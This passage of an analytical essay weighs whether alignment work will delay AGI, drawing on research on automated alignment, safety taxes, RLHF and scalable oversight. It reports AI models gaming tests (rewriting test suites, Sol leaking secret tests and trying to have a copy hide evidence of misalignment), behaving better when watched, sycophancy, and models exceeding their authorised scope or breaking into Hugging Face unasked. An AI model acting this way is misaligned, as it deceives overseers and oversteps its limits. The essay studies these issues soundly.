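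Soares did not offer 25 years as an estimate, and said his real picture was more complicated. He expected long pieces because some sciences have advanced only when somebody rethought their basic concepts. He doubted that anyone could have reached general relativity without a researcher going away for years to rebuild the ideas involved. Sometimes a field also needs a new generation, trained in a half-right theory but young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argued, researchers won't fit them into five years, however large and well funded the field becomes.

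Soares accepted that some alignment work divides easily among many people. His clearest example was an imagined effort in which many researchers study an artificial mind to learn what it is thinking and how. He placed much present-day alignment work between this and work that must be done in sequence, and thought it easier to divide the closer it comes to observing how existing systems behave. Whether alignment involves long stretches of sequential research depends on what it requires. Engineers have often made things work before anyone had a good theory of them, and if developers can align an AGI that way, the research that has to happen in sequence may be short. If the methods that work on present systems fail on much more capable ones, and only a theory could have shown this in advance, Soares's worry about sequential research remains.

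### Learning from successive models

Several alignment researchers now think that developers will not have to get everything right on the first attempt. Companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can fix the problems of one model in a later one. Transformer quotes Garriga-Alonso as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He does not expect a new model to give anyone a decisive advantage, because such models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed a smooth trend. He left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

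If this is right, the space probe is a poor comparison, since engineers can't learn from a probe's failure in time to fix that probe. AI developers also create failures on purpose. They train a model to be misaligned in a particular way, then test whether their methods detect or remove the problem. They call this model organisms research, after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study because they are convenient. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, values such models for testing and refining methods repeatedly.

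Learning from successive models shortens the delay because much of the alignment work happens while capability is still advancing. In the scheduling model above, alignment research would then finish at about the same time as the capability work, so only the final testing of each system would add time. If each model needed an extra month of testing, and developers could not start one until they had finished the last, the sixth would arrive six months late. In practice, companies work on several models at once, which reduces the total delay.

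Leike's account of 2025 is the best evidence that this can work. Early in the year, the new models worried him enough that he wrote a memo inside Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot". But according to the automated audits described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, was much better aligned than the two models Anthropic had released on 22 May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Anthropic made these gains in six months, and the alignment work evidently did not halt its releases, though nobody knows whether the two new models would have come out sooner without it.

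Leike calls the audits very imperfect, partly because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic found that one set of training data made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests. After the company removed that data, the model noticed tests less often and misbehaved less, which suggests that the improvement was mostly real. Leike was judging his own employer's work, and said he could not make the same assessment of other companies' models.

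Yudkowsky still fears that there will be too little time to iterate before AGI. Leike says that alignment researchers are working "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability. This concern applies more to superintelligence than to AGI. A system about as capable as a skilled professional is not very different from the ones developers have been learning from, and other professionals can check its work. The argument from iteration is therefore a better reason to expect little delay before the first AGI than after it.

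### Automated alignment research

AI systems might also do the alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings, reached 0.97 within five days.

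The copies worked for 800 hours in all, which would have taken one copy 33 days without a break, so running them in parallel saved about four weeks. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of copies could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Soares's 900 person-years could be compressed this way, but a thousand copies working at human speed would still need 25 years for his four long pieces. An AI could shorten those only by thinking faster or finding a route with fewer steps.

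The result also did not carry over well to practical use. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had applied the method badly. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to depend on features specific to the data and models the agents had used.

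A later experiment more closely resembles the work companies do before a release. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them and reading one another's results. The best methods reduced all ten problems, and also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on larger models.

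The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, after 6.4 hours on average, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven problems the researchers worked on, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

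The test most relevant to the length of the delay used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's large commercial models. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full process.

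Sixty hours is far less than the three months in Leike's 2022 estimate, but the two figures are for different jobs. Sonnet 5 worked only on the ten problems, and the researchers evaluated the result with the same kind of audit it had been trying to do better on. They did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

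Most of the speed came from quick experiments, with Sonnet 5 trying a new idea roughly every 70 minutes. Chen and colleagues point out that harder problems may appear only when an AI has been working for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each trial took a week, 50 trials in a row would take almost a year. Running ten at a time would cut this to five weeks, but the last ideas could then draw on only four earlier rounds of results. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

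People still had to decide which problems to look for and how to measure them. An agent can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and excluded those results. They warn that an AI that pursued high scores more strongly might tamper with the tests or hide what it was doing, and checking for that would take more time.

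Leike thinks that AI can nevertheless do most of what is needed. In his view, people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could understand and check the AI's work because it would be at a human level and in their own field. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll a little earlier, around the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, so they valued the tools about as much as a team 11–33% larger. That is useful, but far less than the fivefold speedup in the earlier example.

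In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that people could check the work well enough. They worry about questions that have no clear test of success and that people often judge wrongly, such as whether good behaviour in an experiment means that a more capable model will be safe. AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may also make the same errors, so a thousand studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they seem. Leike concedes that his team worked for much of 2025 on training AI for such questions and made little progress.

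In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 gave them strong reason to doubt this, and eighteen years later Einstein's special theory of relativity did without the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on correcting their mistakes this way, because a mistake may be discovered only after a dangerous system is in use.

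The effect of failed alignment research on the date of AGI depends on whether developers know that it has failed. If automated research clearly finds no way to align the next model, a company with a firm rule against proceeding without one will wait. But if the research produces a convincing but mistaken assurance that the model is safe, the company will go ahead on schedule. Developers who took the risk of a false assurance seriously would want independent checks by people or by differently trained AI, which would restore some of the delay that automation had removed.

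## Whether alignment is part of capability

If alignment is only an addition to the work of building a capable system, a company can skip it. Some people argue that no company can, because an AI system that doesn't do what people ask is of little use, however clever it is. The argument has four steps:

1. An AGI must be able to do most of the work that people do.
2. A system that doesn't do what people ask can't do that work.
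3. Developers therefore can't reach AGI without making progress on alignment.
4. Unsolved alignment problems therefore delay AGI, and solving them brings it closer.

Step 4 has two halves, so people can use the same argument to predict both that alignment will slow AGI down and that alignment research will speed it up.

Experience programming with AI can make step 2 appealing. The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* mentions coding tools that delete important files or rewrite a test suite so that a faulty program passes. This looks like incompetence to the user, but the essay argues that such a tool is able to leave the tests alone and learned in training to make tests pass, which isn't always the same as writing the code a user wants.

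### Obedience and endorsed goals

Step 2 depends on what counts as AGI. If the standard is ability, a system that could do any job but often did something else would still be an AGI. The orthogonality thesis allows for such a system. If the standard is useful work, as in OpenAI's definition, a system that ignored instructions would fail it. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates the perception, reasoning and memory that an AGI would need from alignment, which it calls "indispensable" for deployment. That supports expecting AGI to be used later more than it supports expecting AGI to exist later.

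However, the orthogonality thesis is about which systems are possible, and developers can build only the ones that training produces. In training, they give a model tasks, score the results and adjust the model to score better. A model that ignored its tasks would score badly, and its developers would change or discard it. The first AGI will therefore probably do much of what people ask, which makes step 3 plausible if "alignment" means only that.

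But a system can do what people ask without having goals they endorse. An accountant stealing from a firm may keep its books in excellent order, because careless books would attract an audit. An AI system could likewise follow instructions because doing so earns reward in training, or because disobedience would lead its developers to retrain it. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid retraining, and so to obey while people control it. Under step 2, companies therefore have a commercial motive to make systems obedient in work that customers can check, but no motive to wait until the systems' goals are right.

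Obedience can also conflict with endorsed goals. A model that refuses to help someone make a weapon disobeys the user, though most people would want it to refuse.

Some of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum post, points out that if alignment means doing what the programmer intends, a chess program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned. On that definition step 3 is true but isn't very informative, since every missing skill becomes an alignment problem. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* argues that making machines grasp the intent behind our instructions "requires understanding intelligence itself". If so, that part of alignment may have to wait for progress on intelligence, and it can't delay AGI if both arrive together. Current language models already understand most requests well,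 and their cheating on tests is hard to explain as a failure to understand what a test is for.

### Evidence from instruction-following

The best-known evidence for step 2 is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions like it. The researchers hired about 40 people to supply the examples and rankings for RLHF, and trained models of several sizes.

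Raters then compared the models' answers to requests like those OpenAI's customers sent. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used in GPT-3's original training.

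The small model had no more knowledge than the large one, but the extra training made it use that knowledge to answer the request, which was more useful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size. This is strong evidence that alignment, in the sense of doing what was asked, can make existing ability usable. It is weaker evidence that alignment will delay artificial general intelligence, because the remedy required few resources and OpenAI found it within two years of releasing GPT-3.

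The training also made InstructGPT worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, though the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. It had become better at following instructions, including ones its developers would not have wanted it to follow.

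Whether RLHF makes a model less capable seems to depend on the model's size. According to a passage quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness made its large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. Anthropic's researchers found this unsurprising, since behaving well is one more thing to learn and large models learn new things more easily.

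If alignment were part of capability, models that scored higher on general ability would also score higher on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a statistical method to find the single scale that best summarised them. That scale accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They then checked how closely scores on each safety test correlated with it.

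Many safety tests followed general ability closely, including tests of whether a model can recognise wrongdoing and whether it repeats common misconceptions. A more capable model does better on these without anyone working on safety. The researchers warned that companies could therefore present ordinary progress as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing". But resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) did not improve with general ability, and more capable models knew more that would help someone make weapons. The tests that followed capability mostly measure what a model knows about ethics or facts. The parts of safety that concern what a model is willing to do need separate work, which is roughly what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

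### What safety training costs reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have given researchers a new way to measure the performance tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model of 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and tested it on mathematics and science before and after. They compared two sets of refusals, one blunt, with the same short reasoning each time, and the other with long chains of thought. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a model of 7 billion parameters in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Both teams used a shared set of 1,000 requests to measure how often the model gave harmful answers.

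| Model and safety training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, none | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| 32 billion, blunt refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| 32 billion, refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| 7 billion, none | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| 7 billion, blunt refusals | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| 7 billion, blunt refusals in the model's own words | 48.7% | 1.9% |

The two teams used different reasoning tests, so the averages are comparable only between models of the same size. One of Huang and colleagues' three tests is a competition exam with only 30 questions. The untreated model got 12 right and the bluntly trained one got 4.

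Training on blunt refusals made the larger model safe but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training, when it averaged 40.8%. Training on the gentler data lowered its average by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable for developers who teach a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards.

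One of their own results suggested otherwise. A second reasoning model, made by DeepSeek, lost only 1 point on the science test after training on the long refusals. A larger DeepSeek model had written those refusals, so they resembled the way the second model already wrote. Building on this idea, Xie and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model rewrite each refusal in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. This removed more than three quarters of the tax that the blunt refusals had caused, but made the model slightly less safe. On another safety dataset, the rewriting recovered only 3 of the 17 points lost. Much of the tax in these experiments came from how the training data was written, although some remained in every case.

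Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to remove the tax altogether by changing the training method. At each step, safety training calls for one set of small adjustments to the model, *s*, and reasoning training calls for another, *r*. If the two conflict, the product *s*·*r* is negative. Sun and colleagues then replace *s* with

*s*′ = *s* − [min(0, *s*·*r*) / |*r*|²] *r*,

which removes the part of the safety adjustment that would make reasoning worse. Suppose safety training would move the model three units in a direction that has no effect on reasoning and one unit in a direction that harms it. The corrected step keeps the three units and drops the one. The mathematics guarantees this only for very small steps, and dropping part of the adjustment weakens the safety training, so the method also favours reasoning examples that conflict with safety least. The researchers report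 better safety without a loss of reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

Surveys of this research disagree about whether the tax is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax so that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and says that the methods it covers reduced the tax without quite removing it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises researchers to measure safety and usefulness together and not to assume that improving one must reduce the other. The second position fits the newer experiments better, because the loss varied so much with the wording of the refusals.

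None of these measurements gives much reason to expect AGI later. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. The more capable model existed before that training, and a developer who cared only about capability could have kept it. The experiments also measure the effects of teaching a model to refuse requests. Refusal concerns goals people endorse, whereas step 2 is about doing what was asked. The ease of the training suggests that refusal and ability are fairly separate in these models. Xie and colleagues found that as few as 10 examples could produce effective refusals, apparently because the model could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

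### GPT-5.6 Sol and its time horizon

The clearest recent case of misalignment interfering with capability is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested before its release. METR (2026) set out to measure the model's time horizon on software tasks, but found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the task's secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

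METR's estimate of the task length that Sol completes half the time depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research. OpenAI had the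 right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours measures how much capability misalignment wastes only if Sol could have done every one of those tasks honestly. If time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, that factor of 24 equals about 18 months of progress. But Sol may have cheated on some tasks because it couldn't do them, and on those, better alignment would have produced an honest failure and no extra capability. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might remove part of the problem with very little effort.

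Under METR's usual rule, the score is low for a new flagship. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that it is about the same as that of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos. For a customer who cares only about work done within the rules, the cheating may have cancelled most of OpenAI's gain over a rival's earlier model. This is about as close as the evidence comes to supporting step 2. Yet OpenAI still launched the model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which presents Sol as the company's new flagship, appeared 13 days after METR's post. A model can evidently cheat at a record rate on difficult tests and still be worth selling, perhaps because most customers give it shorter jobs or check its work.

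METR was also somewhat reassured by how visible the misbehaviour was, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. OpenAI reported, among other incidents, that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Customers would be as happy, at least for a while, with a model that hid its cheating as with one that had stopped, so commercial pressure wouldn't favour either one, and neither model would delay AGI.

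### Work that nobody can judge

The argument is stronger when it concerns training. Developers improve a model by rewarding good outputs, so they need to be able to tell which outputs are good. In an earlier essay, *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike wrote that the hard problem of alignment is aligning AI on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate, because AI progress doesn't widen the range of tasks that people understand. If nobody can tell a good business strategy or philosophical argument from one that only seems good, feedback can't teach a model to produce good ones. The model would then lack the skill itself, which would delay AGI under any definition.

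Poor feedback can be worse than none. Suppose a system can answer hard questions in two ways. If it works carefully, it gets the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise admits that it doesn't know. If it always answers confidently, it is right half the time. Reviewers reward every answer they believe, and they catch only a fifth of the errors. Careful work is then rewarded 60% of the time and confident guessing 90%, so training teaches the system to guess. Careful work would be rewarded more often only if reviewers caught more than four fifths of the errors.

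OpenAI has had this problem when ordinary users were the reviewers. Its model GPT-4o became so flattering that the company had to withdraw an update. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes this to training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users could judge whether they liked an answer much more easily than whether it was good for them.

Mathematics and programming mostly avoid this difficulty. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the right one or run a program to see whether it works, so a model can practise millions of times without a human judge. DeepSeek used automatic checks like these to train its R1 model to reason. Open models that learned from worked solutions also improved quickly. One of them, used by Huang and colleagues, had improved from 65% to 92% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. But Leike's team made little progress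 in 2025 on questions without a clear test of success. Anthropic had its automated alignment researchers work on failures that have an objective benchmark, partly because human judges might miss their errors on harder questions.

The contrast may exaggerate the real difference in ability. Researchers can measure progress precisely only where they can check answers. METR's time horizons, for instance, come from software tasks. A model might be improving at strategy or philosophy without anyone being able to show it.

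Researchers are also trying to make more work checkable through scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI on work that people can't reliably judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters had read, so they had to rely on the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges, presumably because a false answer is harder to defend against a skilled opponent.

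The judges in that experiment lacked information, but they could follow every argument. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied overseers less capable than the systems they oversee. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it, and rated the models as chess players are rated. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. They estimated that an overseer facing a system with that advantage would succeed in about 52% of debates, but in only 10% of attempts to find a deliberate weakness in a program and 9% of simulated war games. The estimated success rates fell further as the gap grew. This suggests that oversight will help with systems somewhat more capable than their overseers but start to fail as the gap widens,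 although the games may be a poor guide to research or business.

Even if oversight fails, skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks. People who train in mathematics often reason better about other subjects, and no one has to grade them on each. Huang and colleagues' results include a small test of this with LIMO, a model that had learned to reason from worked mathematics problems. It scored 49.5% on difficult science questions, against 40.4% for the same model without that training. But science questions have known answers too, so the result does not show that the skill extends to work nobody can check. Not every test shows a gain, either. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in Xie and colleagues' experiment scored 81% on the 500 mathematics problems, against 19% for an ordinary model of the same size. On a broad test covering 14 disciplines, it scored only 29%,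 against 57% for the ordinary model. Both models had a limit of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which may have cut off the reasoning model's longer answers.

LIMO's science score rose by 9 points, but its rate of harmful answers also rose, from 17% to 30%. The other two reasoning models in the study gained more in science, and their rates of harmful answers rose further, to 51% and 60%. This fits the argument of *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a forum post, that training a model to act intelligently is likely to carry over to new situations, while training it to act on human values is less likely to carry over. Each further skill that carries over from mathematics weakens the case for delay, because it lets developers build capable systems in areas where they can't judge the work. Those systems' unreliable values would make them more dangerous but would not delay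 their arrival.

Some work is hard to judge at first but easier to judge later. An investor can tell after ten years whether a strategy was sound, and a drug company learns from a clinical trial whether a molecule works. A system that had to learn from such results could improve no faster than they arrived. If skills learned on quick tasks do not carry over to slower ones, waiting for results is the most plausible way for a lack of feedback to delay artificial general intelligence by years.

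### Whether RLHF brought AGI closer

If step 4 is right, successful alignment work should already have brought AGI closer. Alignment researchers have argued about whether RLHF did this, since several of its developers hoped to make AI safer. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers could not study the harder problems of learning from human judgement until somebody had made the simple version work.

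On timelines, Christiano argued that other methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also argued that any progress researchers prevented by withholding it would partly return later as a faster and more abrupt advance. In a footnote he added later, he guessed "wildly" that his work at OpenAI in those years had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

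Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought this was far too low. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier and was on its way to becoming the fastest-growing consumer application in history. He believed RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for much longer. He estimated that ChatGPT would add about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF.

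Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its free, convenient chat window and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were. He said there was a modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models that were similar except that one had learned by imitating highly rated answers and the other through RLHF. A commenter who had tried the imitation-trained model and then ChatGPT found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. Neither comparison is conclusive, because OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between models.

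Habryka and Christiano narrowed their disagreement to numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and thought such an increase might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer in total. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into AGI research and the release to set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

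Soon afterwards Habryka thought he had found a natural experiment. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had apparently been trained for several months without RLHF, and it was so hostile to users that he called it "economically unviable". Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. Both men were relying on another commentator's guess about how Microsoft had made Sydney.

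Another critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that one still has to weigh a harm against the benefits. By the same reasoning, his work could have brought AGI closer by no more than the time others would have needed to develop RLHF or something equally useful.

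Even the highest estimate in this exchange, 16 weeks, is small compared with the several years by which forecasters have revised their own dates. But Christiano and Habryka were estimating the effect of one group's early work and one product. If nobody had found a way to make language models follow instructions, the effect on investment would surely have been much larger. Step 4 needs a case like that, where the alignment problem has no quick substitute solution. RLHF was not such a case if Christiano is right about the alternatives, and if Habryka is right, it probably was one for only a few months.

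*The case for a negative alignment tax*, published in 2024, presents the connection that worried Habryka as an advantage. It argues that alignment methods that also make AI more capable would be better than methods that leave capability unchanged, because competing companies would have to adopt them. Its main example is RLHF, which every leading company uses, including those with little interest in safety. It describes a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that alignment work and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive. It also cites OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which did four times as well on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. The open models that Huang and colleagues tested became more harmful as they learned to reason, so reasoning by itself can't explain o1's improvement.

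One reader objected in the comments that RLHF raters reward answers for being both helpful and harmless, and that the gain in capability comes from rewarding helpfulness. Raters who ignored harmlessness would probably produce a model at least as capable, and users who complain about refusals would find it more capable. A reply to *Alignment and capabilities* adds that RLHF's present success may not last, since more capable models could fail in ways that more RLHF can't fix.

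Another reader pointed out that even if alignment research makes AI more useful on average, the first safe AGI may still be harder to build than the first dangerous one. Alignment research could then make both arrive sooner, with the dangerous one still arriving first.

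## Whether systems that are not trusted can be put to use

A company that builds a capable system may still be unable to make full use of it if customers, governments or its own staff do not trust it. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that this could determine when AGI comes into use. He told people who wanted to win a race to AGI that the "binding constraint" on deploying an AGI, the limit that actually holds them back, could well be their ability to align it.

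### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner began by predicting that as AGI approached, the public would react to AI as suddenly as Americans had reacted to covid. In February 2020 most Americans were paying little attention to covid, and a few weeks later the country was in lockdown. He expected the reaction to AI to involve the press, company boards, employees and governments, and thought it would probably be clumsy but too intense for any developer to ignore.

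He then assumed that all these people would demand confidence that a system was safe before anyone used it. He doubted that anybody would let a company deploy an AI with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and asked readers to imagine a drug company applying for approval with similar odds. Lesser dangers would matter too, since a firm could hardly use a model throughout its business if it couldn't tell whether the model would break the law.

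The remaining premise is technical. Developers align current models by having people judge what the models do. Relying on human judgement also limits how well developers can train models on work that nobody can judge. Once a model proposes plans or programs too complicated for people to follow, its supervisors can't reliably recognise bad behaviour, so they can't reliably prevent it. Aschenbrenner thought better methods were possible but too few people were working on them, so he expected the safety of the first superhuman systems to remain ambiguous until very late. If people insist on being confident that a system is safe before they use it, and developers can say only that it is probably safe, its use will be delayed.

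On this argument, even a safe system would be put to use later if its developers could not show that it was safe. The system would already exist during that delay. Aschenbrenner was also writing about systems that surpass people, so the ambiguity he feared may come some time after the first AGI.

### How people have reacted so far

Genewein and colleagues cite public opinion research that found widespread concern about advanced AI and strong support for regulation, even when the question presented regulation as slowing down the benefits. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI responded to the same worries by arguing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

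Shirin Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, describes a stronger reaction in September. An Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Amodei and Altman both urged the industry to slow down. But President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Investors were not put off either. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic, by then a $965 billion company, had filed to go public only days before it suggested that a slowdown might be good for the world.

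So far, the public has expressed alarm but has not forced anyone to keep a system out of use. Aschenbrenner could reply that someone judging the world's response to covid in February 2020 would have observed the same thing. That reply is fair, but it means that almost no amount of calm before AGI could count against him. The comparison is also imperfect, because covid made people ill in every town, whereas the worst AI accidents of 2026 happened on companies' computers, where few voters could see them.

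One of the alarming events he imagined was people using AI to hack major institutions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. Less than two months later, OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

That model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the most dangerous level in the company's safety policy, and required its researchers to use the model only in more secure environments. When it released Astra in September, it limited the strongest of these capabilities to trusted testers. Anthropic had been stricter with its Mythos model. TechCentral.ie reported in June that the company had withheld Mythos from the general public because of its cybersecurity capabilities, and that only a small number of organisations had it.

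Both companies therefore held back abilities that they had already built, which is the kind of delay Aschenbrenner predicted. However, they did so mainly because they did not trust some of the people who might use the models. Even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous if it can break into banks and a customer asks it to. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to misalignment. OpenAI shelved its planned release after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

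Astra's release also shows that a developer can sell most of a system while restricting the rest. A company can train a model to refuse advanced hacking requests and still sell its help with spreadsheets, whereas Aschenbrenner imagined a single decision about whether to deploy an AGI. Misalignment is harder to restrict in this way, because a model that conceals its mistakes might do so in any kind of work. But users can limit what the model has access to. For example, a bank can let an AI draft letters without letting it move money. Distrust of this kind would narrow the uses of an AGI and delay some of them by years, but it would not keep the whole system out of use.

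Restrictions inside a company can have a similarly limited effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, shifted when the August rules came in. In the following week, the amount allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. The amount for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

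OpenAI's researchers had apparently found other uses for the chips, so the restriction left little computing power idle. It may have had a larger effect on their progress, since an experiment on an older model can be less informative than one on the newest. OpenAI did not estimate that effect.

### Whether safety stays ambiguous

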